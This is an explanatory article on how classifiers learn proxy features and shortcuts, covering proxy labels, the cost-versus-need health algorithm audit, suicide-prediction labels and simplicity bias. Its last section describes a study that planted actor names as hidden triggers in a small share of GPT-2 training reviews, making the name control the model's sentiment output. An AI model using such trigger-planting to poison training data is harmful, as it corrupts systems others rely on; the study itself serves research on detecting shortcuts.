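# Learned proxy features in high-stakes classifiers: why predictive words can differ from the concept they are meant to capture

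## Concept, label and feature: what a classifier learns

*To: Anyone. Help Me* (Wollner, 2017) reports that Crisis Text Line, an American service that counsels people by text message, found in its data that the names of common painkillers predicted a call to emergency services more strongly than the word "suicide" did. The service uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to decide whose message a counsellor should answer first. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who may be seriously ill, and websites use them to find abusive comments. In each case, the words or marks that drive the classifier's output can be very different from those a person would use to define risk, illness or abuse.

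To build a classifier, developers collect examples and give each one a label, the recorded value that the classifier has to predict. In Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the examples are the first few messages of past conversations, and the labels come from a survey that counsellors filled in afterwards. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to match its outputs to the labels as closely as possible. Formally, the classifier is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a score, a loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how far that score is from the label *y*, and training searches for the *f* with the smallest average loss over the examples. The score is often a number between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which the service treats a message as urgent. Lowering the threshold catches more of the urgent messages and raises more false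 alarms, but doesn't change what the classifier has learned.

### Two gaps

That formula contains messages and survey answers but not suicide risk, which leaves room for two separate gaps. The first is between the concept, which is what the classifier is supposed to detect, and the label, which is what people recorded. This gap depends on whether they wrote down what they meant. The second is between the label and the features, and it depends on what the classifier uses to predict the label. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use, such as a word, a test order or a mark on a scan.

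Labels differ from concepts because many of the things people most want to detect cannot be observed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. Analysts have to infer these from something observable, and each inference relies on assumptions that may be wrong. A value recorded in place of the concept is a proxy label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care. One American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know their need for care.

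Developers consider more than validity when choosing such labels. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who balanced five criteria, including validity and predictability. Some replaced a candidate label when it proved too hard to predict. That is understandable when data are limited, but a classifier trained on an easily predicted label scores well whether or not the label closely matches the concept.

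A word can be associated with a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies sentence pairs that annotators labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high in pairs containing "never" as in other pairs. To test whether language models trained on the pairs relied on such surface patterns, the researchers removed the patterns from the text while keeping its meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. They confirmed that BERT depended on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs, depended on six.

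Sound classifiers can also depend on misleading cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes models trained on target sounds accompanied by a second sound, such as a car with a man speaking, and then tested without the second sound. Performance dropped significantly for four of the five pairs but not for a dog with a ticking clock, so a model doesn't always come to depend on a misleading cue in its training data.

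A classifier's labels and the features it learns can each differ from the concept, and fixing one does not fix the other. Even if every counsellor's rating were exactly right, a classifier could still predict the ratings from a turn of phrase that has little to do with danger. Likewise, a model that uses only sound medical facts to predict a patient's costs still predicts costs rather than medical need.

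### Five ways a feature can relate to the concept

A proxy feature predicts the label but is not the concept itself. Suppose a classifier has to tell from photographs whether a house is on fire. Flames in one window are *part of the concept*. A barbecue against a wooden wall is a possible *cause*, and scorched brickwork is a *consequence*. A fire engine in the street is a *trace of how people responded*. A newspaper's logo in the corner is an *accident of data collection*. It predicts the label because the developers took their photographs of burning houses from a newspaper and the others from an estate agent.

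All five could predict the label well, but they fail in different circumstances. Flames are dependable almost anywhere, though a fire in the cellar may show none. Most barbecues do not cause a destructive fire. Scorched brick can outlast the fire by years. The fire engine is an excellent predictor in an archive of old photographs, but it is nearly useless to a system that has to decide whether to send one. A similar problem occurs in medicine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The logo stops predicting the label as soon as the pictures come from another source.

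*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a coarser distinction, between correlations that exist in the world and correlations that sampling creates. Its example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often against water, so that correlation would remain even with perfect sampling, while one with a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures would disappear. By this test, only the logo's correlation with fires comes from sampling, because barbecues, scorched brick and fire engines also occur with fires outside the archive.

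Which of the five relations a feature falls into also depends on what the classifier is for, so the concept must be defined first. If the aim were to classify the habitat, according to the paper, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. Similarly, if the aim were to count the houses the fire brigade has visited, a fire engine would not be a proxy.

### Counting: 1,000 invented cases

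How strongly a feature predicts a label depends on the measure used. Suppose 1,000 people write to a helpline and counsellors later label 50 of the conversations high-risk. Each opening message may contain word A, word B, both or neither.

| Messages | Labelled high-risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing word A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Containing word B | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| All messages | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

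The base rate is the share of all cases that carry the label, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Suppose a crude classifier flags every message containing word A. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that carry the label, 20 out of 40, or 50%. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of labelled cases that it flags, 20 out of 50, or 40%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Word A has a lift of 10, meaning the label is 10 times as common among messages containing the word as among all messages. Word B has a precision of 17.5%, a recall of 70% and a lift of 3.5.

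Word A has a much higher lift than word B, but it misses 30 of the 50 people. Word B finds 35 of them but also produces 165 false alarms. Ranking words by lift tends to put rare, predictive words at the top, even when few of the true cases contain them.

Accuracy, the share of all cases sorted correctly, is a poor guide when the base rate is low. Word A has an accuracy of 95%, but so would a program that never flagged anybody. AUC avoids this problem because it depends on the order of the scores rather than on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Word A has an AUC of 0.69 and word B has 0.76, so word B ranks higher on AUC, while word A ranks higher on lift.

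Suppose the helpline also uses word A on a second line, where only 5 conversations in 1,000 are high-risk, and the word is as common as before among both high-risk and other messages. It will flag 2 true cases and about 21 others. Recall and AUC stay the same, but precision falls from 50% to about 9% while lift rises to about 17, so a word can have higher lift and still be a worse alarm. This is a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the cases met in use. The mix of cases has changed, but the word's meaning has not. In a more severe form, the feature no longer predicts the label, as with the newspaper logo.

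All these figures are calculated as if the label were correct. If the counsellors' ratings are inaccurate, a precision of 50% measures how well word A predicts those ratings rather than the concept they were meant to capture.

### What a held-out test cannot show

Developers usually estimate such figures by setting aside a random portion of the examples, training on the rest and testing on the held-out portion. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training examples. It cannot show which feature the classifier relied on, because a random split leaves the same coincidental patterns in both the training and test data.

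In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its appearance. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

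The accuracy of two rules can differ by at most the share of cases on which they give different answers. If a rule that uses only shape and a rule that uses only position give the same answer for 99% of the pictures, their scores will be within one percentage point of each other. If they always agree, their scores will be identical. A larger test set from the same source does not widen the gap, because the rules will agree about as often on it.

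The problem also occurs outside toy examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained production-grade models for images, medical scans, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the chance steps in training. The models scored about equally on held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. Unlike in the surgical ink example, a model here does not need the misleading feature to score well. One of the equally accurate models may be sound, but developers cannot use the held-out score to identify it.

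*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers that both had excellent test accuracy on a standard photo collection with categories such as "horse" and "car". The researchers mapped which parts of each picture drove the output. For horse pictures, the first model's map centred on the horse and rider, while the second's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag lowered the second model's score for "horse" but barely changed the first's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the second model's output from "car" to "horse". The first model also relied on an unintended cue, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges of the pictures.

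That paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse shown in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to solve sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), reported tests that varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it once the taps reached the right number. More demonstrations by questioners who knew the answers would only have added to his record of correct answers.

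Psychologists who study animals call this unintended cue learning, and computer scientists had met versions of it under names such as dataset bias. Geirhos and colleagues drew these strands together in 2020 under the term shortcut learning, for decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail under more demanding conditions. Agreement on an exact definition has not followed, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts a model as taking a shortcut whenever it relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task as intended, even if the correlation holds everywhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) sets a narrower condition, which compares a suspect feature *s* with the core features *c*:

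- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*), so *s* adds information about the target;
- in use, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*), so it adds none.

For high-stakes work, it is more practical to define a shortcut as a proxy feature whose link to the label holds in the training data but fails in conditions where people use the classifier. The same feature can be a shortcut in one hospital and a reasonable predictor in another, and developers can check which by testing on cases from that hospital. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcut learning.

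## When the label is not the concept

A classifier can fit its label perfectly and still rank people wrongly on the concept the label is meant to capture. If training minimises the squared difference between prediction and label, the best possible model gives each person the average label of everyone with the same inputs, *f*\*(*x*) = E[*y* | *x*]. More data labelled the same way can bring a classifier closer to that average, but it doesn't correct any difference between the recorded labels and the concept.

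### A perfect fit that picks the wrong patients

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing care to the patients with the most medical conditions, but trains its model to predict patients' yearly cost. A patient's cost in dollars is 100 times their number of conditions times their access to care. Access is 1.0 in group A and 0.75 in group B, whose members miss a quarter of the treatment they need. A group A patient with three conditions therefore costs 300 dollars, the same as a group B patient with four.

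In each of the two groups, ten patients have one condition, ten have two, and so on up to six. That makes 120 patients, and the hospital has 40 places. Nobody's health or access changes from year to year, so a model given only last year's costs predicts this year's exactly, without information about group membership.

| Ten patients each | Cost (dollars) | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by conditions |
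|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, six conditions | 600 | yes | yes |
| Group A, five conditions | 500 | yes | yes |
| Group B, six conditions | 450 | yes | yes |
| Group A, four conditions | 400 | yes | no |
| Group B, five conditions | 375 | no | yes |

Ranking by cost gives group A 30 of the 40 places, while ranking by number of conditions gives each group 20. Under the cost ranking, ten people with five conditions lose their places to ten people with four, and no measure of how well the model predicts cost will reveal this.

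The two rankings select different people only when access in group B falls below 0.8. If access were 0.9, a person in group B with five conditions would cost 450 dollars, and both rankings would pick the same 40 people. In a real hospital, nobody knows the level of access. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend that modellers state their assumptions about such unobserved variables and work out how much the results depend on them.

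### Construct validity

Social scientists call the thing they want to measure a construct and the procedure that turns it into numbers its operationalisation. In a classifier, these are the concept and the label. Construct validity is how well the numbers measure what people take them to measure. Jacobs and Wallach adapted the idea from political science, education and psychology for use in computer science.

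They distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. A model that judged teachers by their pupils' test results gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's skill is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score looks unreliable. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. In the invented hospital, costs are identical every year, yet ranking patients by cost still puts them in the wrong order.

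The type of error in a label also matters. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, *ĥ* = *h* + *ε*. When the errors average zero, the average of repeated measurements converges on the true value. Collecting more profiles from dating websites will not correct the errors in reported heights, because men exaggerate more often than women and by a larger amount. Similarly, a large training set can average out random errors in a label, but a classifier trained on it will reproduce errors that depend on a person's group.

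Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The weakest is face validity, which means only that the numbers look plausible. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. A reoffending risk score that counts arrests has limited content validity because police arrest some innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. Convergent validity is agreement with established measures of the same concept. This agreement can be misleading, because two scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree.

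A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates with measures of other concepts only as much as the concepts themselves are related. It has predictive validity if it predicts things that should be related to the concept but weren't used to build the measure, as a measure of height should help predict weight. Hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity, means that the measure supports well-founded hypotheses about the concept, such as the link between low social status and poor health. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. For example, when school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers had a reason to teach to the test.

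Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-out data. A held-out test of a cost model compares predicted costs with actual costs, whereas a test of predictive validity compares them with a different measure, such as the patients' blood pressure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used to judge other systems' output.

### Cost in place of need

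*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of a health label against outside evidence. It audits a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The concept was need for care, and the label was a patient's total medical spending over the year.

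The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

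Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later health and costs, which outside researchers rarely get. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* were equally healthy on average, that is, whether E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White], where *H* is a measure of health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

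The algorithm passed the same check when the measure was cost instead of health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the predicted year and White patients $4,995. Both results can hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer specialist visits and inpatient operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors.

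To estimate how many people this affected, they simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure describes an ideal selection, because the simulation used the patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm has in advance.

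Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
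|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's labels fairly well, so a developer looking only at overall performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed its result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

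Doctors had corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores. Picking, within each band, the patients predicted to have the most health conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the real gap in health is wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The programme is meant for the people who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest need, but the audit does not test this assumption.

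### A stroke has to reach the record

Diagnoses used as labels, like costs, depend on what patients and doctors do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, examined which facts in a patient's record predicted a later stroke. Some of the predictors that stood out had more to do with frequent use of health care than with the blood supply to the brain. A stroke enters the data only if a person has symptoms, seeks care and receives the diagnosis, so a model trained on that label also learns who tends to see a doctor.

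If we ignore false diagnoses, the chance of a recorded stroke is a product of three numbers:

P(recorded) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care | stroke) × P(diagnosis | stroke and care)

Suppose two people each have a 2% chance of a stroke. If the first had a stroke, they would seek care 95% of the time and be correctly diagnosed in 90% of those visits, so their chance of a recorded stroke is about 1.7%. The second would seek care 60% of the time and be correctly diagnosed in 70% of those visits, so their chance is about 0.8%. A model that perfectly predicts the chance of a recorded stroke will rate the first person about twice as high, although their true risks are equal. Any sign of regular doctor visits will help the model predict which strokes are recorded.

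The last factor, diagnosis, also differs between groups. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that doctors in Florida emergency departments were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients. Most of the difference arose because doctors tested Black patients less often. The researchers could identify the missed strokes because later evidence can be used to infer that a patient had a stroke, even when the first diagnosis was wrong. A label that uses this later evidence would include strokes that the original diagnosis leaves out.

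### Attempts and deaths in suicide prediction

Several American health systems use models that estimate suicide risk from health records. Their developers usually choose between two labels: a suicide attempt a clinician has coded, or a death officially registered as suicide. Crisis services have a comparable choice between counsellors' ratings and active rescues, in which they call emergency services for someone they are in contact with.

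Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths, which makes them easier to learn from. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* reports that an attempt, fatal or not, followed 0.65% of mental health visits within 90 days, while a death by suicide followed 0.023%. The attempt label is about 28 times as common, and most of the people it covers survived. A model that ranks people well by their risk of an attempt may still rank them poorly by their risk of death, which is a problem if the aim is to prevent deaths.

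Coded suicide attempts leave out people who never sought care or who went to a hospital outside the record system, as well as injuries that a clinician recorded without noting the intent. The label can also change over time because coding practices change, even if behaviour does not. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (Walker, Shortreed and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason to re-evaluate older models before using them.

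Deaths are registered whether or not the person sought care, but an official still has to decide whether a death was a suicide. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* covers 105,946 deaths in the United States between 2003 and 2005 that officials recorded either as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of "undetermined" rather than "suicide" were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. The odds were also higher for people aged 15 to 34 than for older people. Some of the undetermined deaths were not suicides, so these ratios indicate where officials may have missed suicides, but not how many they missed.

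A model trained on deaths recorded as suicides will tend to underestimate the risk in groups whose suicides more often go unrecorded. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested two models on 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits. Both accurately predicted suicide within 90 days for White, Hispanic and Asian patients, but did worse for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race. Coley and colleagues concluded that the models might benefit these three groups less and harm them more.

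Missing labels are only one possible cause. The inputs could also be at fault. Coley warned in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that such models may rest on the assumption that past care reflects actual need. Small numbers are another possible cause, since at a rate of 0.023%, a group that accounts for 1% of 14 million visits contributes only about 32 visits followed by a suicide.

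Small numbers also make accuracy tests hard to interpret. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports zero recall and precision for Black patients in some comparisons. But the test data for attempts recorded in primary care included only one Black patient with an attempt, so recall could only be 0 or 100%. The test data for mental health care included twelve such patients. The results give reason to worry about the models, but they are too uncertain to show how large the disparity is.

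In a statement carried by Medical Xpress in *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), however, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente said that an audit of the suicide-attempt model it uses in Washington State had found no racial or ethnic disparities in the model's performance. This is reassuring about how well the model predicts coded attempts, but it is weaker evidence about attempts that nobody coded, because the cost algorithm also looked fair until researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

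Labels can sometimes be improved. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a project that used written accounts of deaths in 37 states to reclassify deaths of undetermined intent. Using accounts specific to each racial group significantly improved the identification of suicides among Black people.

### The case for a flawed label

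A hospital that insisted on a perfect label for need or danger would have no classifier. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label, because the programme was partly intended to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might have benefited most. Insurers also record costs well, and sicker patients cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

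The alternative to a proxy label is often a doctor's unaided judgement, which can be worse. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Their algorithm learned from the results of tests for blocked coronary arteries, which Obermeyer (2023) describes in slides as a "good (but not perfect) proxy". They found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, and gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

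This label has a serious gap because 98 to 99% of patients never had the test. The researchers therefore looked for later signs of missed heart attacks among the untested. They also compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer, since the shift a patient arrived on was close to random. When the algorithm disagreed with a doctor, the researchers used health outcomes to judge who was mistaken. According to slides for the study posted by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, they did not assume the algorithm was right, because doctors can see things that the data omit.

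A doctor's opinion would have been a poor label for this purpose. Obermeyer notes that many medical classifiers, including well-known ones for eye disease, learn from human labels and so automate human judgement. Checking a classifier against those labels cannot show where the doctors are wrong.

*Descriptive Epidemiology of Female Suicides by Race and Ethnicity* cites earlier work finding that mental health experts predict suicide attempts no better than chance. If that is right, even a label that misses many attempts could improve on current practice. But the improvement could be limited to some groups, which an overall comparison would hide.

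To justify a proxy label, developers need a separate measure of the concept, at least for a sample of cases. In the cost audit, diagnoses and laboratory results served this purpose. With such a measure, developers can check whether people with the same score have the same need regardless of group. A high correlation between label and concept is not enough, because cost and need were highly correlated too. Developers should also train models on other plausible labels and compare the people each model selects. The choice of label matters little if the selections are nearly the same, but if they differ as much as they did in the audit, developers need a reason beyond accuracy for their choice.

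Showing that the model beats unaided judgement requires comparing the two on an outcome that neither the model nor the doctor's opinion determines, such as a heart attack discovered later. This evidence can take a long time to gather for small groups. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* concerns two existing models. American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for 1.1% of visits in one model's earlier validation sample, and none were reported in the other's. The new study included 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian, but recorded only 324 people with a suicide attempt and 37 deaths.

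## Why training favours whatever predicts best

A classifier can learn to rely on a proxy feature even when every label matches the concept. Training only compares the classifier's outputs with the labels, so any feature that adds information about the label lowers the average error, whether or not it is part of the concept.

### A worked example

Suppose half the houses in the earlier photographs are on fire. A core feature is one that belongs to the concept, which here is flames. Flames agree with the label in 80% of the pictures, because they show in 80% of the burning houses, and something that looks like them, such as a sunset in the windows, shows in 20% of the others. The newspaper's logo agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures. Suppose also that the two features are independent among pictures with the same label, so the logo is as likely to be right when the flames are wrong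 as when they are right.

The best possible model adds up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the house is on fire. With equal class sizes, the sum starts at zero. The flames add or subtract ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and the logo adds or subtracts ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. The logo has the larger weight, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree.

| Which features agree with the label | Share of training pictures | Share if the logo agrees only half the time | Model's answer |
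|---|---|---|---|
| Flames and logo | 72% | 40% | right |
| Logo only | 18% | 10% | right |
| Flames only | 8% | 40% | wrong |
| Neither | 2% | 10% | wrong |

The model scores 90% on pictures like those it was trained on. It scores 50% on pictures from a source where the logo matches the label only half the time. A model that used the flames alone would have scored 80% on both.

Training usually minimises a loss that depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Over the training pictures, this loss averages 0.50 for a model that uses only the flames and 0.25 for one that also uses the logo. On the new pictures, the second model's loss rises to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives every house a 50% chance of being on fire.

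Using the logo improves on using the flames alone as long as the logo agrees with the label more than 80% of the time, because the model's accuracy equals that rate of agreement. How much accuracy the model loses when the logo becomes less reliable also depends on what other evidence it uses. Suppose smoke is a second core feature, independent of the others and also right 80% of the time. Flames and smoke have a combined weight of 2.77, which is more than the logo's weight. Accuracy on the training pictures rises to 92.8%, and if the logo becomes worthless, accuracy falls only to 80%, the same as with flames and smoke alone.

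More photographs from the same newspaper and estate agent would not help, because the logo improves predictions on those pictures too. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate model for the training data has to use the misleading feature. They count surgical ink marks in skin-cancer images as an example, since the doctors who drew them may have known things that the image does not show. If the flames were always enough to classify a photograph correctly, the best model could do without the logo, although a trained network might still rely on it.

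### Cues that are easy to learn

In 2020 two papers offered different accounts of why networks learn the features they do. In the first, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued that networks strongly favour simple features. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. For example, colour gives a simple rule for telling white swans from bears that fails on polar bears, while shape gives a complex rule that is almost always right.

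The researchers built data sets in which one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features predicted it every time. The networks scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values between examples, accuracy fell to chance, so the networks were using only that feature. When the researchers removed it, the networks learned the complex features and reached 100%. With the simple feature present, the networks fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they had matched many of the examples it predicted wrongly, but in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

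In a second test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks sorted the pictures perfectly by the digit. Swapping the photographs between pictures did not change their answers or their confidence, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. A burning-house classifier that relied on the logo in this way would not use flames or smoke when the logo stopped predicting fire, and its confidence would not reveal the problem.

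Shah and colleagues constructed all of this data for their experiments, and they conjectured more broadly that simplicity bias explains failures on real data. Later work has supported the effect and narrowed the claim. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues pointed out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied one and established the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are harder for the model to learn.

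The most useful refinement separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. They also deal with a problem that the worked example makes plain, which is that some reliance on a proxy is correct. They therefore measure a network's reliance on the shortcut against that of the statistically optimal classifier:

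bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal model

In the artificial data, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. Scaling up the shortcut made it more available, because it then varied over a wider range in the input. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the scaled-up one, and with enough scaling they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it worse. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard image network also relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

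On this account, a feature can be more available because it is simpler or because it is larger, and the more available it is, the more the model favours it. A model would rely more on a logo printed as a banner across the photograph than on a small one in the corner, even if both predicted the label equally well.

### Equally accurate models, different cues

For the second paper of 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models were equally accurate but often had different faults. The researchers call a training process underspecified when it can produce such models. Both explanations so far, however, imply that two networks trained in the same way on the same data should share the same faults.

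In one study of shortcuts, researchers pretrained BERT, a language model released in 2018, five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model did not need the stereotype to do well.

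D'Amour and colleagues tested fifteen models that used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The models had similar scores on held-out records. When the researchers moved all the entries to a different time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. The decisions that changed also differed between two models that were identical except for their random seed, with most involving different patients or different times in a patient's stay.

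In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary held-out records. This differs from the newspaper logo case, where the best predictor needs the proxy and removing it lowers accuracy on data like the training set. When a proxy is optional, developers can exclude it with little or no loss of accuracy, but they have to know about it first.

### Actor names in film reviews

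Both accounts leave open how common a cue must be before a model picks it up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by planting a cue in the film reviews they used to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The training set held 24,862 reviews, half of each kind, mostly cut to two sentences. In a small share of them, the researchers replaced the actor's name with one of two chosen names, one inserted only into positive reviews and the other only into negative ones. They picked the actors arbitrarily and repeated the experiment with four pairs, such as Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage. They then tested the model on each test review with its original name and with each of the planted names.

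With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the models classified 77% of the original test reviews correctly. Adding the name linked to the opposite label cut accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. With planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the name almost entirely determined the answer. The four models correctly classified between 1% and 7% of the negative reviews containing the name linked to the positive label.

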